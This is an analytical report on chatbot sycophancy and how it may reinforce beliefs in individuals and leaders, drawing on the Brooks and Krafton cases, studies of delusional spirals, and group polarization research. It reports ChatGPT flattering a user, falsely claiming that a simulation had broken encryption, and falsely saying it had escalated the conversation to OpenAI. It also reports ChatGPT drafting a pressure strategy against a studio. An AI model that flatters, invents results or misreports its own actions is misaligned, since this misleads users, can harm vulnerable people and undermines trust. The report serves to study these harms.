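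Jason Calacanis, who hosts a podcast on start-ups, said he could not tell whether Lewis's video was performance art or an episode of illness, and urged someone to help. Max Spero, an AI entrepreneur, called it the first case of "AI-induced psychosis" in a well-respected, high-achieving person. Neither offered clinical evidence, and nobody can establish a person's state of mind from a video and some screenshots. Lewis did not answer Wilkins's request for comment. In the last posts that Tangermann quotes, Lewis insisted that the video was "clarity" and not a collapse, that the system was real and that he had "receipts".

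Lewis dates his belief to 2017, eight years before the video. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022. If his dates are right, ChatGPT elaborated on a belief he already held, which fits the case for entrenchment better than it fits Spero's claim. But Lewis may have reinterpreted earlier events after the conversations began. A full transcript of the conversations could help show which came first, but none is public.

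### How validation escalated in Allan Brooks's conversations

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness, gave the New York Times his entire ChatGPT history. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral* reprints the newspaper's analysis. Over 21 days in May 2025, Brooks spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT, writing 90,000 words and receiving more than a million.

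Brooks began by asking ChatGPT for a simple explanation of pi. When the conversation moved to physics, he said that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, sees this as the point where ChatGPT moved from mostly plain, accurate answers to flattery. It soon called his vague idea about mathematics and time "revolutionary". At midnight, eight hours after the question about pi, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

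Each claim then became a premise for the next. ChatGPT suggested that the theory could help with cryptography. When Brooks wanted proof, ChatGPT falsely reported that a simulation had broken the encryption that protects global payments. If that had been true, the world would have needed a warning, so ChatGPT told Brooks to alert people and drafted the messages. He wrote to security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. Only one person replied, a mathematician at a US federal agency who asked for evidence. The lack of interest should have made the theory less believable, but ChatGPT treated it as support, saying that the others were silent because the findings were so serious, and later that a security agency was probably watching Brooks.

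Brooks doubted the chatbot's claims and asked for a reality check more than 50 times, but he asked the same chatbot. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed the conversations using classifiers (programs that label text automatically) that OpenAI had helped to develop. According to Futurism, they labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. Adler also found that ChatGPT had falsely told Brooks it had escalated the conversation to OpenAI (Fortune, 2025).

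Brooks also lacked the training to judge the mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao told the New York Times that the work mixed precise technical meanings of words with looser ones, which a mathematician would notice. Leaders are often in the same position, since a president who asks about both epidemics and interest rates lacks training in at least one of them.

### What happened when Brooks sought a second opinion

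As the experts' silence continued, Brooks asked ChatGPT whether the whole thing might be a hallucination. It insisted that the work was sound. He then described the theory to Gemini, the chatbot he used at work, which put the chance that it was true at close to 0%. Brooks confronted ChatGPT again, and after a long exchange it said that the discovery was not real.

Gemini also affirmed the breakthroughs when it was shown only the middle of the conversation. The reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts containing fewer than 20 messages and asked for the next reply, and both models responded much as ChatGPT had. The reporters concluded that Gemini had helped Brooks because it received the whole fantastic story in one opening message, instead of building it up piece by piece.

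A leader who wants a second model's opinion would therefore do better to describe the plan from scratch than to paste in the first conversation. Starting a new chat with the same chatbot may not be enough. Toner points out that ChatGPT can draw on earlier chats, a feature OpenAI introduced in February 2025, so the new chat may start with the old one's assumptions.

The models in that test are now old. *DelusionEval* (2026) ran a similar test on current models at a larger scale, using 677 conversation histories built from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals. It had the models continue the conversations and compared their replies with the original chatbots'. The current models still showed behaviours characteristic of spirals.

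### The feedback loop

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism that could produce such conversations. Folie à deux is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

Suppose a user suspects that colleagues are plotting against them and tells a chatbot, which supports the suspicion in fluent, confident prose. The user becomes surer and states the suspicion more strongly. Because the chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, its next answer goes further too. Meanwhile, the user may become attached to the chatbot and spend less time with people who would disagree. In this account, the chatbot's replies escalate along with the user's belief, whereas Chandra and colleagues' simulated bots flattered at a fixed rate.

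To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with varying levels of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personalities, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. The result shows only how this model responds to paranoid language, because the simulation included no humans. Two members of the team report similar dynamics among patients in UK clinics, but they accept that it is hard to infer cause from such reports.

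The loop does not require mental illness, though Dohnány and colleagues expect people with some conditions to be at greater risk. People with psychosis, for example, tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence. People with psychiatric diagnoses are also lonelier on average, and lonely people may talk to chatbots for longer.

### What psychiatrists dispute

Psychiatrists disagree about whether a chatbot can cause delusions in a healthy person or only worsens an existing condition. In *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances and the student Ramos blame chatbots for a long list of harms, including psychosis, and call for them to be regulated like medicines. They drew their evidence largely from the news and describe it as "necessarily anecdotal".

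*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) presents one of the strongest published cases for a chatbot playing a causal role in delusions. A university student in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, used ChatGPT intensely for eight weeks, first for his thesis and then for personal advice. He became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from US tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. He was admitted to a psychiatric ward, and seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

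But a clean medical history does not rule out a hidden vulnerability. Mania also makes people sleep less, talk more and think their ideas are brilliant, so long nights with a chatbot could be an early symptom rather than a cause. A single case cannot show whether the student would have become ill without ChatGPT. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, reviewed 35 reported cases and described chatbot use as only "temporally associated" with the start or worsening of symptoms. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest that a user's vulnerabilities interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements.

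Even a complete transcript does not settle how to explain Brooks's episode. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of it, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks disputes the significance of the cannabis, and his own therapist told the reporters that he did not think Brooks was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks is now suing OpenAI (Milton, 2026, *Man vs. Machine*), so he has a legal interest in how people explain the episode. The transcript does show that ChatGPT's praise came before his grandest claims.

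Nielsen and Osler (2026) argue in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that the label "AI psychosis" lumps together different conditions because the same technology appears in all of them. People with different disorders may believe that their neighbours are spying on them, but psychiatrists do not treat "neighbour psychosis" as a single illness. Grandiose and persecutory delusions also existed long before chatbots.

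Much of this dispute is about whether chatbots can create delusions. Merely strengthening a leader's mistaken belief would also be harmful, and most participants think chatbots can plausibly do that.

### How common such conversations are

The Human Line Project, a support group founded in March 2025, has published the best-known count of cases, which a BBC investigation put at 414, according to a summary by Audience Intelligence. The Logic reports that the group has helped 357 people, while Michigan Public (2026) reported that it had around 200 members in January 2026, some of them relatives of those affected. Irish Tech News quotes a March 2026 Guardian report saying that the group's stories included 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations.

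These numbers measure different things, and none of them is a rate. People come to the group because something has gone badly wrong, so its cases are probably more severe than average. Many others who had such conversations will never have heard of it. The same cases also appear in other sources. The group referred 12 of the 19 people whose chats appear in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, and some of the 19 had already featured in prominent news stories. A reader could easily count the same person three times, from a newspaper, a study and the group's total.

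OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania each week. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* quotes this figure but warns that it rests on automated analysis. Georgetown Law notes that OpenAI did not explain its method in detail. The figure also includes people who would have been ill anyway, so it is little help in estimating how many became ill because of ChatGPT.

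The most detailed evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and outside researchers. The study used Claude to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) showed severe "reality distortion potential", meaning that the chatbot had confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. About one in 2,100 (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it.

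The two percentages overlap but measure different things, because the researchers also looked for adopted beliefs in conversations with only moderate potential. They think 0.048% is probably an underestimate, because people seldom return to a chat to report what they did. But the classifier could also have mistaken an unusual but true belief for a distorted one. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale, so it could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones. Because the study counted conversations rather than people, it cannot show what share of users enter a spiral. It also examined each conversation separately, so it could not follow a spiral for three weeks, as the New York Times did with Brooks.

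Sharma, McCain and colleagues also found that the most common source of possible distortion was sycophantic validation, not invented facts. The beliefs involved were most often about what other people were thinking. Leaders ask about such beliefs when, for example, a president wants to know whether a rival is bluffing or a chief executive wants to know whether a director is disloyal. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. OpenAI's April 2025 update had rewarded this kind of rating.

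### What the cases imply for leaders

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued that Lewis's posts contradict the idea that such episodes happen only to people of low status, although he assumed that Lewis was unusually susceptible for a fund manager. If his reading of the posts is right, this one case shows that success does not make a person immune. It does not show whether leaders are at more or less risk than other people, and none of the figures above counts leaders separately. The case is weaker evidence about whether expertise protects people, because a person can invest in an AI company without knowing why a model imitates the style of a prompt.

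Power could make it harder to escape a spiral. Brooks wrote to government agencies, and because almost nobody answered, he eventually asked Gemini. A president who wrote to the same agencies would get a meeting, probably with officials who had a reason to find something promising in the theory. Wilkins and Tangermann report no decision at Bedrock that resulted from Lewis's conversations, so his case does not show what happens when someone uses their authority to act on such beliefs.

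The cases also differ from the more ordinary danger of a leader becoming too sure of a bad policy. Lewis's posts alarmed other investors within days because the claims were so strange. A president who wrongly believes that sanctions are working would alarm nobody, especially if the cabinet believed it too. Nielsen and Osler describe psychosis as, in part, a loss of connection with the world that people share, and a cabinet that agrees on a mistake still has that connection. They also describe a milder process, "existential drift", in which a person retreats into a private view of the world while still feeling in touch with everyone else, without necessarily becoming psychotic. That may be closer to what could happen to an isolated leader, but so far it is a philosophical proposal that has not been tested with measurements.

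Brooks's circle of friends is the closest thing to a leadership group in these cases. ChatGPT wrote business plans that included jobs for them, and several came to share his excitement. One was his best friend of 20 years, who admitted to being a little jealous.

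## Whether leaders respond to AI advice as other people do

A chief executive or a president can act on a chatbot's answer the same day, while Allan Brooks could do little about his discovery except write to people who ignored him. Researchers have run at least one experiment on executives, but most other evidence about leaders comes from a lawsuit and from press reports about two presidents.

Most executives use AI far less than Brooks did. Fortune (2026) describes a National Bureau of Economic Research study of 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About two-thirds used AI, but only for about 1.5 hours a week on average, and 25% did not use it at work. Brooks averaged 100 hours a week during his three weeks with ChatGPT. The executives' average does not separate advice from uses such as drafting emails, and a few executives may use AI much more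 than the average. Still, 1.5 hours a week is much longer than the conversations in most of the experiments, which lasted minutes.

### An experiment on executives' forecasts

In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) report testing whether ChatGPT helped nearly 300 managers and executives forecast a share price. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes the procedure. Each participant saw a chart of the recent share price of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, and privately forecast what the price would be in a month. The researchers then split the participants at random. Some could ask ChatGPT about the shares but could not talk to colleagues, while the rest discussed the shares in small groups without AI. Everyone then made a second forecast.

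The two groups began with similar expectations. Executives who consulted ChatGPT then raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the discussion group's were significantly more accurate.

The researchers measured overconfidence by whether people gave forecasts with decimals, on the theory that someone who predicts $131.40 instead of $130 claims to know more than anyone can. Executives became more likely to do this after using ChatGPT and less likely after talking to colleagues. This measure is indirect, because ChatGPT might have supplied a figure with decimals that an executive copied without feeling any surer of it. Asking people for a range they were 80% sure of would have been a better test.

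The experiment had no group that made a second forecast without advice, so it cannot show how much of the change came from ChatGPT. If executives who reconsidered without advice would have lowered their forecasts by $2, ChatGPT added about $7 and colleagues made almost no difference. If they would have raised them by $3, ChatGPT added only about $2 and colleagues took off about $5. The experiment does support a comparison between the two kinds of advice, which left the groups about $7.31 apart, and this is useful to a chief executive choosing between consulting a chatbot and meeting with colleagues.

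The accuracy result depends heavily on how one company's share price happened to move. If Nvidia's price had jumped, the more optimistic forecasts might have been more accurate. The version of ChatGPT used also had no live market data, which current chatbots can usually look up.

The researchers also did not measure sycophancy. A sycophantic chatbot would make optimists more optimistic and pessimists more pessimistic, whereas a chatbot that gave optimistic answers about Nvidia would raise everyone's forecast. Both could produce the same average change. For example, forecasts would rise by $5 on average if ChatGPT raised all of them by $5, or if three-quarters of the executives were optimists and ChatGPT moved everyone's forecast $10 in the direction they already leaned.

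There is some evidence that ChatGPT tends to be optimistic. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) tested GPT-4 on 9,959 cases, each covering one company's shares in one month. Its average forecast for the next month was a gain of 2.2%, which would compound to about 30% a year. Flattery cannot explain this optimism, because the test included no executive's opinion to flatter. Parra-Moyano and colleagues' own explanations include ChatGPT's tendency to assume that a trend will continue, and executives' respect for its detailed, confident answers.

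Executives are also overconfident about markets without AI advice. The same paper cites surveys in which executives gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the market's return, but the return fell inside those ranges only 36% of the time. GPT-4's ranges were much better, so a leader might gain more from asking a chatbot how wrong a forecast could be than from asking for the forecast.

Everyone in the experiment was a manager or an executive, so it cannot show whether leaders respond more or less strongly than other people. Confidence changed in the same direction as Conlon and Schwardmann found among members of the public, but accuracy did not, since errors shrank in those of their tasks that had a correct answer. The type of question probably matters more here than the seniority of the person asking, because a chatbot can calculate the tax on a given income but cannot reliably predict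 next month's share price.

### What ChatGPT told Krafton's chief executive

The most detailed record of a leader acting on a chatbot's advice comes from a Delaware judge in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (Will, 2026). In 2021 Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, bought Unknown Worlds, which made the underwater game Subnautica, for $500 million. It also promised an earnout of up to $250 million, depending on the studio's later revenue. The contract left the studio's two founders and its head, Ted Gill, in control of operations, and Krafton could dismiss them only for causes such as fraud or a felony.

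By May 2025 the studio was preparing to release a sequel. Krafton's finance team forecast that a successful release would trigger an earnout of about $191.8 million, roughly twice its estimate of the studio's value. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, had led the purchase of the studio. He thought Krafton had overpaid, and feared paying the earnout would make him look like a "pushover". He already held this view and had begun to consider firing the studio's leaders before ChatGPT first appears in the court's account.

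On 2 June, Krafton's head of corporate development, Maria Park, warned Kim that even a dismissal with cause would probably leave the earnout in place and expose the company to "lawsuit and reputation risk". Kim then asked ChatGPT. Its first answer on record, that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel", was unwelcome and supported Park's warning.

Kim complained to Maria Park about the contract but did not give up. At ChatGPT's suggestion, he formed a task force called Project X, which was to negotiate a deal on the earnout or carry out a "Take Over" of the studio. He then asked ChatGPT what to do if the negotiations failed, and it wrote a strategy for a "No-Deal" scenario. The strategy advised Krafton to:

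- present the dispute to the public as a matter of quality and fans' trust
- lock down the studio's code and its right to publish on Steam, the main online shop for PC games
- prepare legal materials and log all communications
- combine legal and financial pressure with incentives, so that moderates at the studio could push for a compromise.

Will found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. It posted a message on the studio's websites falsely claiming that the founders were considering an invitation to lead work on the sequel again. It also took control of the Steam page, so the studio could not release the game. When talks stalled in late June, Krafton's head of strategy suggested that a takeover might be easier, and Kim replied, "Set a date." Krafton dismissed Gill and the founders on 1 July.

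In March 2026, Will ruled that Krafton had breached the contract, reinstated Gill and extended the earnout period by the length of his absence. The court will decide at a later stage how much Krafton owes, if anything.

ChatGPT contradicted Kim on the point he cared about most, whether Krafton could escape the payment, but it helped him once he asked how to win the dispute instead. A human consultant might have done the same. This differs from the usual picture of sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells a leader that a bad plan is good. The summary of the strategy that Will quotes includes leaving room for negotiation and seeking outside advice, and it does not include firing anyone. In those respects, the strategy was milder than what Krafton did.

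A chatbot can therefore help entrench a leader's position without endorsing it. A detailed plan makes a doubtful goal look achievable, and the leader may take the chatbot's help as approval. Experiments that measure agreement with a user's opinion would not detect this.

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the chat about cancelling the earnout, so nobody can reconstruct the whole exchange. When he told Maria Park that ChatGPT had said cancelling would be difficult, he wrote "Now, chatgpt starts to answer". This might mean that earlier answers had been more encouraging, or it might just be how he wrote.

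The court quotes no warning from a lawyer in its account of these weeks. Krafton's Legal Department joined the discussions by the end of May and wrote a letter demanding that the founders return to their old roles. Lawyers' advice to clients is normally confidential, so lawyers could have warned Kim without the court seeing it. His questions to ChatGPT had less protection. *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, a note from the law firm Sidley, cautions that executives' prompts may become evidence when they don't involve a lawyer's advice.

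The case also cannot show what Kim would have done without ChatGPT. He was already angry about the contract, and at least one senior colleague encouraged the takeover. He might have got a similar plan from consultants, though it would have taken longer and one of them might have objected.

### What Trump asked Grok

Cortellessa's Time profile *What Trump Has Built* (2026) first reported that Donald Trump asked Grok about capturing Nicolás Maduro, as part of a longer session. According to the passage that Goddard reprints, Elon Musk visited the Oval Office for a private meeting, and Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and his legacy. Grok predicted that Venezuelans would celebrate the capture, and officials said Trump was impressed with it after they did.

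Later articles made the story more dramatic. Tomazin (2026), in *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked*, begins by saying that Trump spent hours asking whether Venezuelans would celebrate. In Time's passage, he spent those hours on his presidency and legacy. Raw Story's *'Hard to convince him to do anything'* (2026) claims that close advisers are alarmed by how much weight Trump gives to Grok. It also reports that aides showed him polling on public fears about AI, and that he ignored it because Grok had already convinced him. But in the quoted remarks, the aide doesn't mention Grok, and says that Trump "just really just didn't seem to care" and was used to people coming back to him after an outrage. This is better evidence that Trump ignores his advisers than that Grok has replaced them.

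If the officials' account is right, Trump came to trust Grok more because its prediction came true. One correct prediction is weak evidence that an adviser can be trusted, especially when it is also what the leader hoped to hear. For example, a president might hope that an operation will be popular and consult an adviser who is equally likely to be a flatterer or an honest expert. The flatterer always predicts what the president wants, and the expert is right four times out of five. If the adviser predicts that the operation will be popular, and it is, the president should become slightly less sure that the adviser is honest. The probability falls from 50% to about 44%, because the flatterer was certain to make that prediction and the expert had only an 80% chance of making it. Unwelcome advice would have been much more informative, because the flatterer never gives any.

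None of this shows that Grok flattered Trump about Venezuela or determined whether the operation went ahead. Maduro's unpopularity was widely known, so a frank adviser could have given the same answer. Time's passage does not include Grok's answers about Trump's legacy, so readers can't tell from it whether those were flattering.

The question about Venezuela was also narrow. Grok correctly predicted celebrations, but people can celebrate a dictator's capture even if the operation doesn't achieve its aims. Tomazin points out that by October 2026 Venezuelans had still not been able to vote in free elections. A leader who judges a chatbot by the questions it answered well can overlook more important questions that nobody asked it.

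Trump has disclosed little else about how he uses AI. He told journalists in September that he used it, but when pressed on how, he answered, "Well, I don't want to tell you that" (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*).

### How South Korea's president used Gemini

On 21 October 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, posted a chatbot's response on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". Critics had objected to his inviting the heads of two new investigative and prosecution agencies to Cabinet meetings, because those agencies might one day investigate him or his government. According to Yi (2026), *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*, the response was that excluding the agency heads would contradict the law that places them under the president's authority.

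Opposition politicians then asked Gemini too. One asked whether the officials' attendance could undermine confidence in neutral investigations, and Gemini's answer was that it could. Another told a parliamentary hearing that, according to Gemini, regular attendance was inappropriate. The lawmaker Na Kyung-won accused Lee of obtaining "a biased answer through a biased question". The leader of the main opposition party also reported an answer from Gemini that Lee's criminal trials, which courts had suspended when he took office, should resume.

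According to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), the newspaper Chosun Ilbo gave Gemini a more open question, asking whether it was right to have the officials attend. Gemini replied that the practice was uncommon under the rules for Cabinet meetings and that the officials were in principle not among the attendees. But in the answer Lee posted, Gemini called the case against their attendance sophistry. The strong wording suggests that Lee's question may have invited a rebuttal, though the reports do not give his exact prompt.

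Gemini may not have been sycophantic in supporting both sides, because they asked it different things. Lee asked what the law allows, while his opponents mostly asked what is wise. A practice can be legal, unusual and bad for public trust, so Gemini could have answered everyone honestly. The politicians also chose which answers to publish, and none had a reason to post an unhelpful one. Han also cites researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who say chatbots can give different answers even to identical questions. A proper test would put each side's question to Gemini many times from accounts with no history.

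Lee's office denied that Gemini had influenced him. It said the argument was already the president's own conviction, and that he had made it publicly in Cabinet on 13 October, eight days before the post (박, 2026, *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐*). Lee said he had cited Gemini to show that the criticism contradicted basic facts, not because he didn't know the answer.

If so, he already held his opinion and used the chatbot's answer as seemingly neutral support in an ongoing argument. This could still do harm, because an official who might have questioned the president's reading of the law now has to question Gemini's answer as well. In this case, his opponents questioned it at once, because they could see the answer and ask their own questions.

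### Whether AI flattery shaped decisions on Iran

The United States began a war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and American forces used AI extensively. The available reporting does not support the claim that AI flattery shaped American decisions. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) covers the main criticism. A targeting system called Maven helped the US and Israel strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but months later they still had not won. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken speed and scale for military success. That may be a form of overconfidence, but it came from the number of targets destroyed rather than from a chatbot's praise.

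*Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026) quotes a sworn statement from the Defense Department's chief AI officer that a government version of Grok also helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The statement was part of the administration's effort to protect a data centre from a pollution lawsuit, so the officer had a reason to emphasise Grok's usefulness. It describes military planning and logistics and does not mention advice to the president.

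In the most alarming incident, a chatbot's wrong guess about a Chinese ship's cargo nearly led to a clash with China. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) relays a CNN report that a military analyst had asked the chatbot to examine the cargo list of the ship, which was in the Middle East. A false answer can be sycophantic if it confirms what the user already suspects, but nothing in the report suggests that this one did.

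Tomazin writes that success in Venezuela emboldened Trump to attack Iran in the expectation of another quick victory. If Grok had made him more confident about Venezuela, it could have contributed indirectly to that decision. But no evidence shows that it did, and a successful military operation would embolden a president even without a chatbot. The claim is speculation because none of these reports cites a document in which an AI flattered a US leader about Iran.

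### Reasons leaders may be more or less exposed

Privacy is probably the best reason to think leaders are more exposed than other people. Senator Tommy Tuberville told the Washington Post that he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about issues such as Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Nobody in his office would hear the question or the answer. Lee's critics could challenge a loaded question because he had published the reply, but colleagues cannot do this when a leader only repeats the conclusion in a meeting. Kim's deleted logs show that even a court may not be able to recover the conversation. The legal risk that Sidley describes could make executives more careful about what they ask, or it could just lead them to delete their conversations.

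Leaders also hear less disagreement and can act faster. Kim turned ChatGPT's suggestions into company policy within weeks. An ordinary user with the same strategy document would have needed to persuade someone in authority, who might have refused.

Staff are a leader's main protection. Maria Park gave Kim an accurate warning before he asked ChatGPT anything, and Lee's office had lawyers who could check his reading of the law. Few members of the public discussing a family quarrel with a chatbot have such help. But better information protects leaders only if they are willing to let it stop them. Kim overrode both Park's warning and the candid answers ChatGPT gave him at first. Heavily flattered chief executives similarly heard the bad news but did not change course.

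Rivals can be more effective than staff because they do not need the leader's permission to object. Lee faced an opposition that contradicted him within days, and Krafton faced sellers who could sue. Neither rival prevented the original decision, though the lawsuit reversed much of Krafton's. A leader without a free opposition or independent courts lacks this protection.

Long experience of flattery might also protect leaders, since a president who hears compliments all day may give one more less weight than a lonely user would. However, research on chief executives suggests that receiving more flattery from people goes with greater overconfidence. Yarhi-Milo's warning also implies that a chatbot's approval may be harder to discount than a subordinate's, because it doesn't look like flattery. Knowing that a chatbot is unreliable is not enough protection either. In April 2026, when Lee met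 Demis Hassabis, the head of the Google laboratory that develops Gemini, he remarked that Gemini sometimes missed the question. Six months later he published one of its answers as proof that his critics were wrong.

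## Whether one leader's reinforced belief becomes the group's belief

A president who becomes surer of a plan after talking to a chatbot usually still has to discuss it with a cabinet. The ministers might talk the president out of the plan, or they might come to share the president's certainty and add to it. Much depends on what they thought beforehand, because discussion tends to strengthen opinions a group already shares and weaken those that divide it.

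### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

Group polarization is the finding that people who lean the same way usually lean further that way after discussing the matter. In an early experiment, in 1961, participants advised an imaginary person who was choosing between a safe option and a riskier but more attractive one, and they recommended more risk after a discussion than before it. Later work showed that discussion could also make groups more cautious if they leaned towards caution at the start. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, count more than 200 studies that found polarization in groups whose members all leaned the same way.

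Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested the effect on 63 citizens of Colorado. People from mostly liberal Boulder and people from mostly conservative Colorado Springs met in separate groups, which all discussed affirmative action, global warming and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative, so the two cities ended up further apart. Members' views also became more alike within each group. That could matter more to a cabinet than the shift, since ministers who think alike are less likely to notice one another's mistakes.

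Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, attributes the effect to two main mechanisms, one of which is a limited pool of arguments. Suppose three ministers favour sanctions, and each knows two reasons for them and one against. If the reasons in favour are all different but the objection is the same, then after sharing them each minister knows six reasons for sanctions and still only one against. Every minister has learned something true, but the group's knowledge was one-sided from the start.

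The other mechanism is social influence, including people's wish to compare well with others in the group. A minister proud of being tough on a hostile neighbour may discover that everyone else is just as tough, and then propose something harsher to stand out. Brauer and colleagues cite experiments in which people became more extreme just from learning where others stood, without any discussion.

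They also tested whether people talk themselves into stronger views. They formed 35 groups of four students who broadly agreed on five political issues, such as health care or the military budget. The students met in pairs for a minute at a time, and each spoke for 30 seconds on an assigned issue. A fixed schedule made each student speak up to six times on some issues and not at all on others. How often students spoke about an issue was almost unrelated to how often they heard about it, so the researchers could separate the two effects. Students became more extreme on the issues they had spoken about more often. This effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. A second experiment confirmed this by telling some groups to repeat one another's arguments and others to avoid doing so.

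A leader who spends an evening developing a plan with an agreeable chatbot also states the same view repeatedly and sees the chatbot repeat it with approval, so the leader might become more extreme before the meeting starts. But the students spoke to people, and typing to a chatbot may not have the same effect.

### When discussion brings a group back towards the middle

Leadership groups often contain people who disagree. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments in which 455 undergraduates joined groups made up of two opposed camps. Discussion should drive the camps apart if people mainly want to compare well with their own camp, but bring them together if arguments matter more, because each side hears new ones. The camps moved strongly towards each other. The usual group polarization also appeared, but was much smaller. The camps converged less on popular topics,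 probably because their members had already heard more of the arguments.

These results suggest that if a chief executive wanted to give a new product $60 million and a finance director wanted to give it $40 million, they would move closer together after both made their case. They would probably move less if they had been having the same argument for months.

Even groups that start on one side do not always polarize. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined 21 Deliberative Polls, events where members of the public discuss policy in small groups. They scored attitudes from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, so a group whose average moved from 0.6 to 0.7 had polarized and one that moved from 0.6 to 0.5 had moderated. Across 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue, they found no routine polarization and a slight tendency towards moderation. Members' views became a little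 more alike, so a group can become more uniform without becoming more extreme. One of the researchers, James Fishkin, has run such polls for decades and has a stake in showing that they work.

Sunstein's explanation is that Fishkin's participants receive materials with competing claims about each issue, whereas members supplied the arguments themselves in the experiments that found polarization. A chatbot could have either effect. If a cabinet asked it for the best case on each side, its answer would resemble Fishkin's materials. If ministers who already favoured sanctions each asked it for supporting arguments, its answers would add to a one-sided pool.

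### Groupthink and the pressure to agree

A group can also make a bad decision without becoming more extreme. In groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis popularised in a 1972 book, a group puts harmony ahead of testing its plans. Psychology Notes HQ's *Group Polarization vs Groupthink* lists its signs as an illusion of invulnerability, pressure on dissenters to stay quiet, and a shared effort to rationalise poor choices. A cabinet could settle on mild sanctions and still show all of these signs if a minister who knew the sanctions would fail was afraid to say so.

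Janis developed the idea of groupthink by studying foreign policy fiascoes, which is a weak way to test it. Governments that made good decisions may have been just as close-knit and impatient with dissent, and studying only failures would not show this. Later tests have had mixed results. Groupthink is therefore better treated as a list of warning signs than as a proven cause of bad decisions.

The evidence that people conform to a majority is stronger. Sunstein describes Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people judged which of three lines matched a fourth while everyone else in the room was secretly working with the experimenter. People normally made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but when the others all gave the same wrong answer, the error rate rose to 36.8%. The others had no power over the participant's career, whereas a president can usually dismiss a minister.

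### How AI could enter the discussion

Members of a leadership group might each consult a chatbot privately before they meet. De Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, argue that this could improve the discussion. They draw on a theory that people reason mainly to argue for their own views and to find fault with other people's. In their proposal, each member first forms an opinion alone. A chatbot then helps strengthen the argument, with some light flattery, and finally raises the objections colleagues are likely to make. The group would then hear a well-prepared case for each position and could look for weak points in each.

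De Jong and colleagues present a proposal, not an experiment, and it depends on members who disagree but want to find the truth. They accept that like-minded people often fail to examine one another's arguments. They also warn that consulting a chatbot too early may lead all members to frame the problem the same way.

Like-minded members who prepare separately may also mistake one set of evidence for several. Suppose three ministers are each 50% sure that sanctions are working. Each asks a chatbot, and all three receive the same three confirming facts. If each fact multiplies the odds by 1.5, each minister should become 77% sure. At the meeting, each says they have looked into the question and are 77% sure, but not why. If the cabinet treats the three reports as independent, it multiplies the odds by 1.5 nine times and becomes 97% sure. It should have stayed at 77%, because it still has only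 three facts.

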